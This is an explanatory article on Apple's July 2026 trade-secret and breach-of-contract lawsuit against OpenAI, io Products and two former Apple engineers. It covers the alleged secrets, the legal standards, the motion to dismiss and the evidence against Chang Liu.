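# Apple's July 2026 trade-secret complaint against OpenAI: what it alleges and what it asks for

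## Who is suing whom, and what is a trade secret?

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the United States District Court for the Northern District of California. The case, *Apple Inc. v. Liu*, is in the court's San Jose division. In its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), Apple accuses former employees of stealing its trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit. OpenAI is preparing to sell its first consumer devices, and Apple alleges that OpenAI has been using confidential information about Apple's hardware, manufacturing and suppliers to bring those devices to market faster.

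OpenAI and the two former Apple employees in the case deny the allegations, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). OpenAI wrote in a public reply that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. On 27 November 2026 it countersued, alleging that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). The trial of Apple's claims is scheduled for 19 July 2027.

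### The defendants

Apple sued two people and three companies.

Chang Liu worked at Apple for eight years as a senior system electrical engineer on the iPhone line. He left on 22 January 2026 and joined OpenAI's technical staff the same month.

Tang Yew Tan, who goes by Tang Tan, spent 24 years at Apple and rose from product designer to vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, as Fortune (2026) reported. He left in 2024, co-founded the hardware start-up io Products and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

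The corporate defendants are OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose); and io Products, which OpenAI now owns. Apple treats the first two as a single party, which it calls "OpenAI". It sues io separately but also argues that io is OpenAI's "alter ego", the legal term for a company with no real existence apart from another. As evidence, Apple cites corporate filings that give the same San Francisco address for all three, and the fact that Brendan Herron, io's chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer, has been an OpenAI employee since 2023. Apple says it worries that a court order against OpenAI alone would leave io free to set up another shell company and carry on.

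Both men signed Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement (IPA), a confidentiality contract that Apple requires employees to sign. The IPA requires any lawsuit about it to take place in Santa Clara County, which is one reason the case is in San Jose. The case is in federal court because Apple is suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 federal law that lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. Apple makes six claims, some under the DTSA and some for breach of the IPA.

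Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng appears repeatedly in Apple's complaint, which quotes her messages with Liu at length, but Apple has not sued her in this case. She was Liu's colleague at Apple and stayed there for about three months after he left, then joined OpenAI in April 2026.

### io and OpenAI's planned devices

Former Apple executives founded io in 2024. The best known is Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists him among io's founders in its note on the case, but he is not a defendant. Apple names only Tan in its account of io's founding and refers to the rest as "other former senior Apple executives".

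OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would buy io for about $6.5 billion, and Inquisitr dates the acquisition itself to July. Apple describes io as OpenAI's "dedicated hardware vehicle" from 2024 on, a year before the purchase. Apple will have to prove that io was building hardware for OpenAI that early, but doing so would make it easier to hold OpenAI responsible for what io's founders did before the deal.

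OpenAI has said little about what it is building. It confirmed in November 2025 that it had finished its first prototypes. In July 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, spoke in an interview of a "family of devices" that was "coming soon", but gave no date, as Gangwar reported in *Not just one* (2026). Everything more specific comes from press reports:

- In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that the first product could be a smart speaker with a camera, due in early 2027. OpenAI was also working on a smart lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).
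- In July Bloomberg described a speaker with no screen, a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, as Constantin wrote in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026).
- By August Bloomberg had the shape (a doughnut) and a price of more than $300, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). The same device is portable, roughly the size of a puck, and may launch in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*

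Apple says its iPhone engineering would be useful to a company making a speaker because much of what it calls secret isn't specific to phones, such as how to test a circuit board, how to finish metal, and which supplier can make a given part. Apple also says that OpenAI has turned to companies in Apple's supply chain, naming the iPhone assembler Foxconn and the component makers Luxshare and Goertek. Using the same suppliers as a competitor is ordinary business, so shared suppliers alone show only that the two companies' hardware work overlaps.

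Apple also offers a motive. It says OpenAI was under pressure from investors, found hardware harder and slower than expected, and took "unlawful shortcuts". Apple cites a news report for the investor pressure but nothing for the claim that OpenAI was struggling with the hardware, and this part of the story is best read as Apple's theory of why a theft would have happened.

### The ChatGPT partnership

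The two companies are also business partners. Apple builds ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, under a written agreement, and the partnership was still running when Apple sued, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).

The companies' relationship was already strained by then. In May 2026, two months before Apple's lawsuit, OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple over how Apple had integrated ChatGPT, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking cited in The Star's *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026). Apple had meanwhile been relying on Google for more advanced AI, as Fortune (2026) noted in August, while OpenAI moved into devices and recruited Apple's staff.

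Apple has kept the lawsuit legally separate from that quarrel, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) called the suit "a major rupture" in the partnership. In footnote 13 of the complaint, Apple states that the ChatGPT agreement "is not at issue here" and that the alleged thefts have no connection to it. The counterclaims that Inquisitr describes are about staff, suppliers and OpenAI's own hardware files. The case will probably not show whether Apple promoted ChatGPT as well as it had promised.

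### What counts as a trade secret

Congress put the definitions that govern Apple's DTSA claims in section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code. Almost any business, technical or engineering information can be a trade secret, whether someone has written it down or not. It has to meet two conditions:

1. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
2. The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

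Unlike patents, trade secrets are not registered, so nobody has checked in advance whether Apple's information qualifies. Apple has to show in court that each secret it relies on does.

The same section defines two forms of misappropriation. The first is acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. The second is disclosing or using the secret without the owner's consent, either after getting it by improper means or while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who did so or who had a duty to keep it secret. (A further provision covers secrets that reach a person by accident or mistake.) Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or getting someone else to break one. They do not include working out the secret independently or taking a product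 apart to see how it works (reverse engineering), so OpenAI may buy an iPhone and learn what it can from it.

If Apple proves that a defendant knowingly obtained a secret by improper means, it does not also have to prove that the secret ended up in an OpenAI product, although how much money is at stake may depend heavily on that.

Suppose an engineer spends ten years designing kettles. She learns how to read a failure report, choose a thermostat and tell when a supplier is bluffing, and she may use all of this at a rival firm as soon as she joins. But suppose she also copies her old employer's spreadsheet of how forty thermostat designs failed and what each one cost. The file took years of testing to compile, the employer protected it with a password, and it would be valuable to a rival. Copying it for the new job is very likely misappropriation.

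The harder case is in between, where she leaves the spreadsheet behind but remembers which design won. Information in someone's head can still be a trade secret, so "I only remembered it" is not a complete defence. But no one can unlearn ten years of experience, so courts have to decide where skill stops and the secret starts. Apple's allegations cover both downloaded files, where the line is fairly clear, and what former employees knew and the questions they asked because they knew it, where the line is much less clear.

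The number of people who have moved from Apple to OpenAI proves little. Apple counts more than four hundred former employees there, and OpenAI gives about the same figure. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is not illegal in California, according to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He thought it would be "a problem for OpenAI" if employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them. Apple concedes that, with so many former employees there, it is "not surprising" that some people at OpenAI know confidential things about Apple, but its complaint is about what they allegedly did with that knowledge.

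Apple also argues that any information that fails the two conditions for a trade secret is still confidential information, meaning information that an employee or partner has promised to keep private. Liu and Tan made that promise in the IPA, so either of them could be liable for breach of contract over a file that doesn't qualify as a trade secret.

### How far to trust a complaint

A complaint is the document in which a plaintiff sets out its allegations, its legal claims and what it wants from the court. It is not evidence, and no judge vets it before it becomes public. *Apple OpenAI Trade Secret Lawsuit*, an explainer for non-lawyers by the law firm Sierra IP Law, describes Apple's allegations as "claims, not court findings". Federal rules require lawyers to have evidence for the facts they allege, or good reason to expect some. But lawyers choose what to quote and what to leave out,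 and they write to persuade, as when Apple calls OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core".

Apple's complaint makes some statements "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their client believes to be true but does not know firsthand. Some of these are trivial, such as the cities where Liu and Tan live, but others are important. Apple alleges only on this basis that OpenAI controlled io's hiring, its choice of suppliers and its decisions about what to build, and that Liu used his access to Apple's network storage to download material for Peng to study before her OpenAI interview. On both points Apple is drawing an inference, and the defendants may have another explanation.

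Apple says in paragraph 54 that its examples come from an internal investigation of its own devices and systems. Many of the most striking quotations are from messages Apple found on laptops it had issued to employees, and a footnote also mentions server logs, which automatically record who opened which files. Such records are better evidence than rumour because they date from the time of the events, and a written joke about having access to a former employer's files is hard to explain away later.

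But this evidence comes only from Apple's side. It can show what left Apple and perhaps what people said about it, though much less about what anyone at OpenAI then did with it. Apple admits to having "virtually no visibility" into OpenAI and io. It expects to fill the gap through discovery, when each side must hand over documents and give testimony. Until then, Apple's claims that someone took information are generally better supported than its claims that OpenAI built anything with it.

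The defendants also say Apple got some of this material through unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he had left the company, Inquisitr reports. OpenAI has published other messages between Liu and Apple employees in its reply, so the complaint does not include the whole correspondence.

The companies also give different accounts of the run-up to the lawsuit. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to raise its concerns and ask what precautions OpenAI was taking, and never heard back. OpenAI says it wishes Apple had raised "these issues" before suing. Both could be true if the February letter was a general warning that left out the specific allegations about Liu and Tan, which would fit Apple's remark that its investigation was then in its early stages. The companies agree that Liu's last day at Apple was 22 January 2026 and that Tan worked there for more than 24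 years.

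## Which information does Apple say was taken?

Apple says people took a presentation, a bundle of technical files, a way of finishing metal and a few other things. It identifies these where the complaint describes particular events. Earlier, in paragraph 40, the complaint gives a much longer list of the trade secrets Apple owns, in five broad categories that run to about three pages. They cover nearly everything involved in making a phone, from the layout of a circuit to the names of the small companies that supply Apple's suppliers.

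OpenAI bases much of its defence on the difference between the two lists, arguing that Apple has described whole fields of engineering without naming a secret.

### The five categories

Apple calls its first category "Hardware Engineering and Product Design". It includes circuit designs, component layouts, power management methods, the designs of unreleased products and the schedules for finishing them. Apple also includes its methods of testing for interference and its solutions to it. A phone's radios and fast processors sit close together in a small case and can disrupt one another, so engineers have to find a layout and shielding that keep the signals apart, then test whether they work.

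Apple says it often designs the specialised machines in its suppliers' factories. The manufacturing and industrial design trade secrets it claims include those machines, how it arranges them, and its metal alloys and finishes. They also include its expertise in "Design for Manufacturability", which means adjusting a design so that a factory can reliably make millions of copies. Part of that work is setting tolerances, or how far a part may differ from its intended size. Tolerances must be strict enough that the parts fit together, but not so strict that the factory throws away usable parts.

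Apple lists batteries, displays, touch and sound systems, and power-management chips as component technologies that it develops with suppliers for its own products. It claims as trade secrets the specifications it sets for these parts and the identities of the specialised companies that help develop them. Ownership could be harder to show here than for Apple's own circuit designs, because suppliers also have knowledge that they didn't get from Apple. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects that OpenAI may attribute some of this information to the suppliers' independent capabilities.

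Testing and development methods include test data, simulations of how a product ages, the steps for approving a design for production, and ways of weighing performance against cost and reliability. Apple also claims its failure analyses and what it calls "negative know-how", meaning knowledge of which approaches it tried and rejected. The spreadsheet of failed thermostats in the kettle example is negative know-how. Such knowledge can be as valuable as a working design, because a rival who knows that a certain glue fails after a year of heat doesn't have to spend a year testing it. If OpenAI avoided a dead end because of something it learned from Apple, the finished device would not show it, so Apple would need messages or testimony to prove the connection.

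Supply chain and business operations is the broadest category. Apple lists its supplier contracts, how it approves suppliers and divides orders among them, and how it gets components to the right factory on time. It also lists the identities of its suppliers. The complaint names Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek, so any secret must lie in the less well-known companies behind them. Apple also includes records of who works on which project, because a competitor could use them to decide whom to hire.

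Apple also claims that its knowledge of how to coordinate suppliers, factories and its own teams is "a trade secret in its own right". Lowenstein Sandler points out that this claim takes Apple's theory beyond individual documents. It is probably the vaguest secret in the complaint, since nobody could put it in a file. A vice president with 24 years at Apple would know this kind of thing without taking any documents, which makes it very hard to separate from ordinary experience.

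Apple makes the same argument for the value of every category. It says it has spent hundreds of billions of dollars and several decades on this information, and that a competitor who had it could skip much of the research and reach the market sooner and at lower cost. This is plausible for Apple's hardware knowledge as a whole. But Apple has to prove the value of each secret separately, and its total spending on hardware won't help a jury decide what one test procedure is worth.

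### The items Apple connects to an event

The table below lists the six items Apple describes most specifically. Apple doesn't sort them into its own categories, so the category column gives the closest fit.

| Item | Closest category | Paragraphs | Person or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation on making and testing circuit boards | Testing and development methods | 59 | Liu |
| Compilation of technical files, over a thousand pages | Unclear, probably hardware engineering | 58 | Liu |
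| Multi-step metal-finishing process | Manufacturing and industrial design | 80–82 | OpenAI and io; Apple says Tan knew of the restrictions on its use |
| "Need to Know" document on exit procedures | None fits well | 73, 84 | Tan, OpenAI |
| Internal project code names | Hardware engineering and product design | 69, 75(d) | Tan and other interviewers |
| Physical parts, such as batteries and circuit boards | Component technologies | 70, 75(c) | Tan and other interviewers |

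Apple gives the most detail about the circuit-board presentation. It concerns MLBs, which Apple defines as "multi-layer or main logic boards"; a main logic board is the principal circuit board in a device. According to Apple, the presentation explains, with photographs, how to make and test the boards, what data the tests produce and how to interpret it. Apple says it also identifies the test equipment and the faults each machine can diagnose. This information could plausibly save a company building its first devices a good deal of time, even if the device is a speaker and not a phone.

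Apple describes the compilation in much less detail. It says the pages reflect confidential work that Liu and others did at Apple, but doesn't name a product or subject. The presentation and the compilation are the only files it singles out from the "dozens" it says Liu downloaded. Many of the files were marked confidential, which is evidence of how Apple regarded them but doesn't make them trade secrets.

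The metal-finishing secret has to be in the steps that produce the finish, since anyone can see the result on an Apple product. Apple says it developed those steps over many years and that OpenAI misled an Apple partner into carrying them out. Apple doesn't reveal which metal or finish it means.

The exit-procedure document, the code names and the parts are weaker candidates for trade secrets:

- The exit document describes the security checks Apple makes when someone leaves. Knowing about them might help an employee leave quietly, but it wouldn't help anyone build a speaker, and Apple would have to explain why the document has economic value to a competitor.
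- OpenAI supported its request for dismissal with a website that lists Apple's code names, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit*. A name that anyone can look up isn't secret. Apple objects that the judge may not consider the website at this stage, and its larger point is about how interviewers used the names, which it says was to ask about unreleased products.
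- Whether a part is secret depends on whether the product is on sale, since anyone may buy an iPhone and take out the battery. OpenAI says Tan asked for "shipped" parts, as reported in iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026). Apple replies that he asked a candidate for internal components she had worked on, and that nobody needs a "show and tell" for products already in the shops, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI's bid to dismiss lawsuit*. In the complaint Apple doesn't identify the products these parts came from.

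Apple can rely on the IPA for items that turn out not to be trade secrets, but only against Liu and Tan, who signed it. All of Apple's claims against OpenAI and io are under the DTSA, so Apple can't win damages from the companies for a document that is merely confidential. It could still use such a document as evidence. For example, if OpenAI did give recruits Apple's exit procedures, a jury might conclude that OpenAI expected the recruits to have something to hide.

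Apple describes other material too briefly for an outsider to judge whether it was secret or valuable. It says departing employees emailed themselves engineering data and manufacturing documents, and that Peng kept Liu up to date on Apple's active projects and choice of vendors. It also says OpenAI asked a supplier whose work includes power and batteries about specific confidential components. The closest Apple comes to identifying specific supply-chain information is its allegation that Tan emailed himself information about Apple's suppliers in the months before he left.

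### Artificial intelligence is not the subject

Apple doesn't accuse OpenAI of taking an AI model, training data or the code behind Siri. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the dispute does not centre on AI models and software.

Apple mentions AI in only two descriptions of its information. In the hardware category, it lists "AI and machine learning integration data" developed for its devices. It doesn't explain the phrase, which could mean measurements of how well AI features run on a particular chip, or something else. Later, Apple says departing employees sent "AI-related materials", among other things, to their personal email accounts, but it doesn't explain what the materials were or name who sent them.

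OpenAI had little obvious reason to want Apple's AI, since Apple was using OpenAI's. It had a clearer reason to want information about hardware, because it had never sold a physical product.

### How Apple says it kept the information secret

Paragraphs 42 to 52 of the complaint describe Apple's security measures. Apple has to plead that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, because that is one of the two conditions for a trade secret. Strict rules also make it harder for a former employee to claim they didn't know a file was confidential.

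The measures Apple describes fall roughly into four groups:

- **Employees.** They sign the IPA and take a course on business conduct every year, which covers confidentiality. When they leave, Apple reminds them of their obligations and requires them to return laptops, phones and badges.
- **Files.** Apple gives access to a project's files only to people who are working on it and have authorisation. It uses encryption, passwords and checks on the device, and says it cuts off access to network storage when an employee leaves.
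- **Buildings.** Apple has locks, guards and cameras. A badge may open only certain buildings or parts of them, and anyone without a badge needs an escort.
- **Suppliers.** They sign confidentiality agreements and have to provide physical security of their own. Apple uses code names with them, makes them track confidential materials (including the disposal of scrap from sensitive components) and has its own process for shipping prototypes.

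Apple describes extensive security measures, and if they work as described, a court would probably find them reasonable. OpenAI says they didn't work that way in practice. Apple acknowledges in its complaint that Liu could still get into its network storage weeks after he left. It blames a rare and previously unknown bug in its login system, says it fixed the bug quickly, and says the few other users affected do not appear to have taken anything.

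In its public reply, OpenAI calls leftover access "a common issue with Apple" and says that former employees can still have access to Apple files without wanting them or knowing about them. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI also argued in court that Apple encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work. The messages OpenAI published give this some support. About a week after Liu's last day, an Apple colleague who had been copying work files from Liu's iCloud account wrote to say they had now signed out of it. iClarified reports that OpenAI considers these failures enough on their own for the judge to dismiss the trade-secret claims.

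That seems too strong. The law requires only reasonable measures, so a company wouldn't normally lose trade-secret protection over one bug in a well-guarded system. A habit of leaving accounts open would hurt Apple's case more, but so far OpenAI has supported that claim with only one employee's messages. Apple's internal records of who kept access, and for how long, should settle much of this. Leftover access to network storage also matters more for some items than others, and has little to do with how well Apple guarded a metal-finishing process at a partner's workshop.

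### Has Apple identified a secret at all?

In August 2026 OpenAI and the other defendants filed a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case because the complaint states no valid claim even if the facts it alleges are true. One of their main arguments was that Apple had never properly identified a protectable trade secret, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

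They developed the argument in a second brief on 26 August. They wrote that Apple must say what the secret is, why it qualifies for protection, and how a defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. All three must concern the same information and the same defendant, they argued. They dismissed what Apple offers instead as "vague categories and catch-alls", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple's trade secret theft lawsuit tossed*. Their examples include "component architecture", "confidential testing data" and "supplier relationships", all from paragraph 40.

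The underlying problem is fairness. A defendant who doesn't know what the secret is can't show that it was already public or that its own engineers worked it out independently. A plaintiff that can read the defendant's files before listing its secrets may also be tempted to claim whatever it finds there.

Apple replied to the original motion on 19 August in a 32-page brief. It said that the complaint "sufficiently identifies specific trade secrets" and cited earlier cases in which courts had accepted a similar level of detail. It accused OpenAI of picking out the vaguest phrase, "supplier relationships", and ignoring the rest. It also argued that describing its secrets in detail in a public filing would reveal them.

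This last argument is only partly convincing, because parties can file sensitive material under seal, where the public can't read it. But OpenAI, a would-be competitor, would still receive a sealed list.

Apple's claim over the circuit-board presentation comes close to passing OpenAI's three-part test against Liu, because Apple names the document, explains why its contents would be valuable, and says Liu downloaded it without permission after leaving. The claim is weaker against OpenAI, because Apple has to connect the download to the company and offers little direct evidence that anyone there other than Liu saw the file. The general claim to "component architecture" fails the test against everyone.

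### The 2025 ruling Apple relies on

Apple relies mainly on *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025) on this point, an opinion by Judge Anthony Johnstone of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California.

Quintara and Ruifeng are Californian companies that analyse DNA sequences. They did business together from 2013 until 2019. Quintara says Ruifeng then locked it out of its office, took its equipment and hired its employees. Quintara sued under the DTSA over nine trade secrets, including its "marketing plan" and its customer database.

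The trial judge, William Alsup, wanted more detail before the two sides exchanged documents, so he borrowed a rule from California's trade-secret law that requires a plaintiff to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery about them begins. He ordered Quintara to number its secrets and list the elements of each one, like the claims at the end of a patent. Quintara filed a longer description under seal, which split up some of the secrets and brought the total to eleven. Alsup decided that only two met the standard and struck the other nine. Quintara later dropped one of those two and lost on the other before a jury.

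The Ninth Circuit held that Alsup had gone too far. Johnstone wrote that the DTSA does not require a plaintiff to identify its secrets precisely from the start. Whether a description is precise enough is a question of fact, so a court should usually decide it at trial or at summary judgment (a ruling without a trial, when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts). Johnstone recognised that plaintiffs can have good commercial reasons to be vague early on, because a rival can learn from a precise description where the real secrets are. He expected the two sides to refine the list as they exchange requests during discovery.

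Apple brought all its trade-secret claims under the DTSA. The California rule doesn't apply to claims brought solely under that law, according to Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025). That may be one reason Apple didn't also sue under California's trade-secret statute, though Apple hasn't given its reasons.

But part of the opinion is bad for Apple. Johnstone repeated an earlier holding that a plaintiff can't prove a trade secret with "catchall" phrases or by identifying categories. The plaintiff has to separate the secret from what skilled people in the trade already know. OpenAI's wording about "categories and catch-alls" is very close to that holding. If Apple went to trial with only paragraph 40, it would probably lose.

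The ruling also concerned secrets that Alsup had struck out during discovery. The Ninth Circuit did not decide how much a plaintiff must put in a complaint to survive a motion to dismiss. Trial judges can still manage how and when the parties disclose trade secrets, which could help defendants, as the law firm Skadden noted in *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025). Defendants might still cite older cases to argue that a plaintiff must identify its secrets early if it wants discovery, according to White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California*.

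Still, *Quintara* makes it harder for OpenAI to end the case on this argument alone. If courts normally decide later whether a description is precise enough, a judge has less reason to dismiss a complaint early for being imprecise, especially one that describes at least one document in some detail. The judge in Apple's case, Edward Davila, had not ruled on the motion by the hearing of 14 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) described it as a separate pending request.

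### The list that Apple gave the defendants

By mid-October Apple had given the defendants something more detailed, called a preliminary trade secret identification. The public knows of it from Davila's 13 October order on early discovery, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes. The defendants had argued that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files. Davila called this argument "not entirely frivolous", given how much Apple was asking for, but said it ignored the identification Apple had already provided.

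The list's contents do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how many secrets it covers or whether they include the six items in the table. Its existence weakens OpenAI's complaint about not being told what the secrets are, though it doesn't show that the descriptions are good enough. The word "preliminary" suggests Apple expects to revise the list, much as Johnstone's opinion allows.

Apple's document requests offer a few hints. It asked for all of OpenAI's research and development records on metal finishes, power management and battery functions for consumer hardware. Those subjects match the metal-finishing process and the questions to the battery supplier. Davila refused to order early disclosure of such broad records and left them to ordinary discovery. By then, Apple was also treating at least one individual file as a trade secret. According to the order, Apple's forensic expert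 concluded that Liu used such a file in March 2026, while the defendants' expert reported no evidence that he used one with any AI platform.

Several of Apple's requests covered "Apple Originated Information", a term Davila found "amorphous as currently defined". He postponed a decision on those requests and gave Apple five days to consult the defendants and propose something narrower. He was criticising the wording of a request for documents, not the list of trade secrets, but the list presents a similar difficulty. With more than four hundred former Apple employees at OpenAI, a loose definition could cover almost anything they know.

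On 15 October, two days after that order, the defendants signed an agreement not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential or trade-secret information, and Davila approved it the next day. The agreement did not decide whether anyone had taken trade secrets, and no court had ruled on this by 23 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

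## What does Apple say Chang Liu did?

Apple's most detailed allegations are about Liu. It says he kept a company laptop when he left, found he could still access Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of files while working on hardware for OpenAI. It also says he helped his former colleague Alyssa Peng, who is not a defendant, prepare for an interview at OpenAI.

Apple found the security flaw in its storage system while it was looking into messages between the two, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). Those messages make up much of its evidence. The complaint quotes them in fragments, the longest a single sentence, and Apple supplies the context, so some of the worst-sounding parts of the story are in Apple's words rather than Liu's.

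### The laptops

Liu's last day at Apple was 22 January 2026. Apple says it tried around then to confirm that he had returned his devices, arrange an exit interview and have him sign a reminder of his confidentiality duties, and that he didn't respond. It also says he kept at least one Apple computer. Apple cites no document for any of this in the complaint, but the claim about the computer now appears well supported. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit* reports that in August Liu's lawyers handed over a MacBook he had used after leaving.

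Apple says it found a message on a former colleague's work laptop in which Liu told Peng, within hours of leaving, "I still have another computer". According to Apple, Liu planned to use that computer to open confidential information and discuss it with Peng that evening. Apple paraphrases the plan, and the words it quotes show only that Liu had another computer. If the paraphrase is accurate, the message would be damning, because it would mean Liu intended from the first day to keep reading Apple's files.

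Apple also says that within weeks Liu used Peng's work computer, which could connect to Apple's network, while she still worked there and he did not. The complaint quotes no messages and cites no logs to support this, and it doesn't say what he did on the computer.

### The network storage

Apple's engineers keep project files in a cloud storage system hosted by an outside company. Apple says that on or around 9 February, more than two weeks after his last day, Liu discovered that a login bug still let him in. He told Peng, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny." (Apple put the words in brackets.) Peng replied, "I'm ready." Apple presents this as eagerness to join in, but doesn't say what she was ready for. *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) summarises the allegation as Peng stepping in to help.

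The "LOL" message is good evidence that Liu knew his access should have ended, since he found it funny that it still worked. It doesn't prove that he took anything, because he could have logged off without doing so.

Apple says he didn't close it. Apple alleges that over several weeks he downloaded presentations, spreadsheets, PDFs and other documents, including the circuit-board presentation and the thousand-page compilation. It alleges that he also sent Peng links to files and pointed her to particular project folders. Apple says it cut off his access once it discovered the problem, but gives no date.

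Apple's evidence for the downloads is probably the server logs it mentions in a footnote contrasting Liu with the few other people affected by the bug. Apple hasn't attached a list of files or dates to its account of the downloads, but it should be able to produce one, and the downloads are likely to be among the easier parts of its case to prove.

### The updates, the interview and LINE

Apple says information also went from Peng to Liu. For months, while he was at OpenAI and she was still at Apple, she allegedly gave him frequent updates on confidential projects, engineering details and decisions about vendors, and the two discussed the projects in depth. Apple quotes none of these updates, though they may well be in the messages it has. Its claim that a "steadily flowing stream" of trade secrets informed Liu's work at OpenAI is an inference.

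Before Peng left, Liu allegedly coached her on how to copy files from Apple workstations. Apple quotes his purpose, "to avoid trouble with the security team", but not the advice itself. Apple obviously means that he was helping her evade the security team, but the quoted words could also describe advice on following its rules.

The interview preparation rests on a mixture of messages and inference:

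- Liu told Peng that another former Apple employee had "fumbled" questions from Tang Tan about a secret project for an unreleased product. Apple cites messages on its own devices for this.
- He told her which confidential material to study. Apple states this as fact, but doesn't quote the instruction.
- He used his access to the network storage to "download[] some info" for her. Apple alleges this only on information and belief. The empty brackets mean that Apple removed the end of the verb, and the fragment doesn't reveal who did the downloading, or from where.

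Server logs could help with the last of these. Apple's inference would be strong if Liu's account opened files about that same project shortly before Peng's interview. If the logs contain no such record, "some info" could be almost anything, including public material about OpenAI.

Liu also told Peng that they should talk privately on LINE, a messaging app. Apple says he wanted to avoid detection. It has evidence of the suggestion but infers the motive, which is plausible given what else the two were allegedly discussing. However, according to messages OpenAI published, on 27 January Liu asked a different Apple colleague, whose laptop was still signed in to Liu's account, to sign out of his messages because "my new company stuff" might show up there. He may have had the same worry about Peng's laptop, which would be a less sinister reason for using LINE. The court has since ordered the defendants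 to hand over the LINE conversations, which should show his reason.

Peng got an offer from OpenAI and left Apple on 16 April.

### OpenAI's version

In its August motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that former colleagues consulted Liu after he left Apple and that he did not access Apple's information without authorisation, 9to5Mac reported. In a filing on 31 August, OpenAI said Liu opened the files "on behalf of Apple employees, for Apple work purposes" and that they "are irrelevant" to his job at OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026).

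The messages that OpenAI published on 3 August give this some support. On Liu's last day, he and an Apple colleague appear to have been copying his work files so that his team could keep them. On 27 January the colleague asked him about the plan for shipping something whose name OpenAI has blacked out, and added, "you are the best. Even if you don't work here anymore". On 14 February the colleague asked for a refresher on another technical point and the name of an engineer who might know about it. On 5 March Liu answered a question about how one part of a device supplied power to another by giving the name of a team folder, a diagram to look for and some people to contact. Someone else on the thread then wrote that "this is highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

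Liu's old team still treated him as a colleague after he left, and Apple omitted this from its complaint. It also makes him look less secretive when he left than Apple suggests.

But the messages don't explain the downloads. In most of them Liu seems to be answering from memory. Nobody asks him to log in to the network storage or fetch a file, and in March he told his former colleagues where they could look for themselves. The dates don't fit well either, because he told Peng about the access several days before the request of 14 February. Apple made a similar objection in its reply to the motion. It said it hadn't accused Liu of answering his former manager's questions, and that "a manager's transition question is not authorization" (as quoted by 9to5Mac) to raid its files.

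OpenAI could make a better argument from the fact that Peng was an Apple employee until April. If Liu opened files to help with her Apple work, he was doing roughly what OpenAI describes, and sending an Apple employee a link to an Apple file doesn't by itself disclose anything outside the company. But this argument wouldn't explain the files that Liu downloaded and kept, and coaching someone for an OpenAI interview is hard to call Apple work.

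After 9 February, Liu knew about his access and was joking about it. OpenAI's criticism that Apple leaves former employees with access they don't want or know about may be fair, but it doesn't apply to him after that date.

### What Apple says it found on the MacBook

The July complaint contains very little about what Liu did with the files. Apple tried to provide more detail on 31 August, after an early forensic examination of the MacBook that Liu's lawyers had returned.

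Apple's most important claim from that examination concerns a circuit schematic, a diagram of a circuit's components and connections. Apple says Liu downloaded a confidential one in March, two months after he left, and used it at OpenAI. He allegedly loaded it into LTspice, a program that simulates how a circuit will behave. He then messaged people that he had run the simulation for work on power conversion, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Apple’s New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026). Power conversion turns the voltage from a battery or wall socket into the voltages that chips need, in speakers as well as phones.

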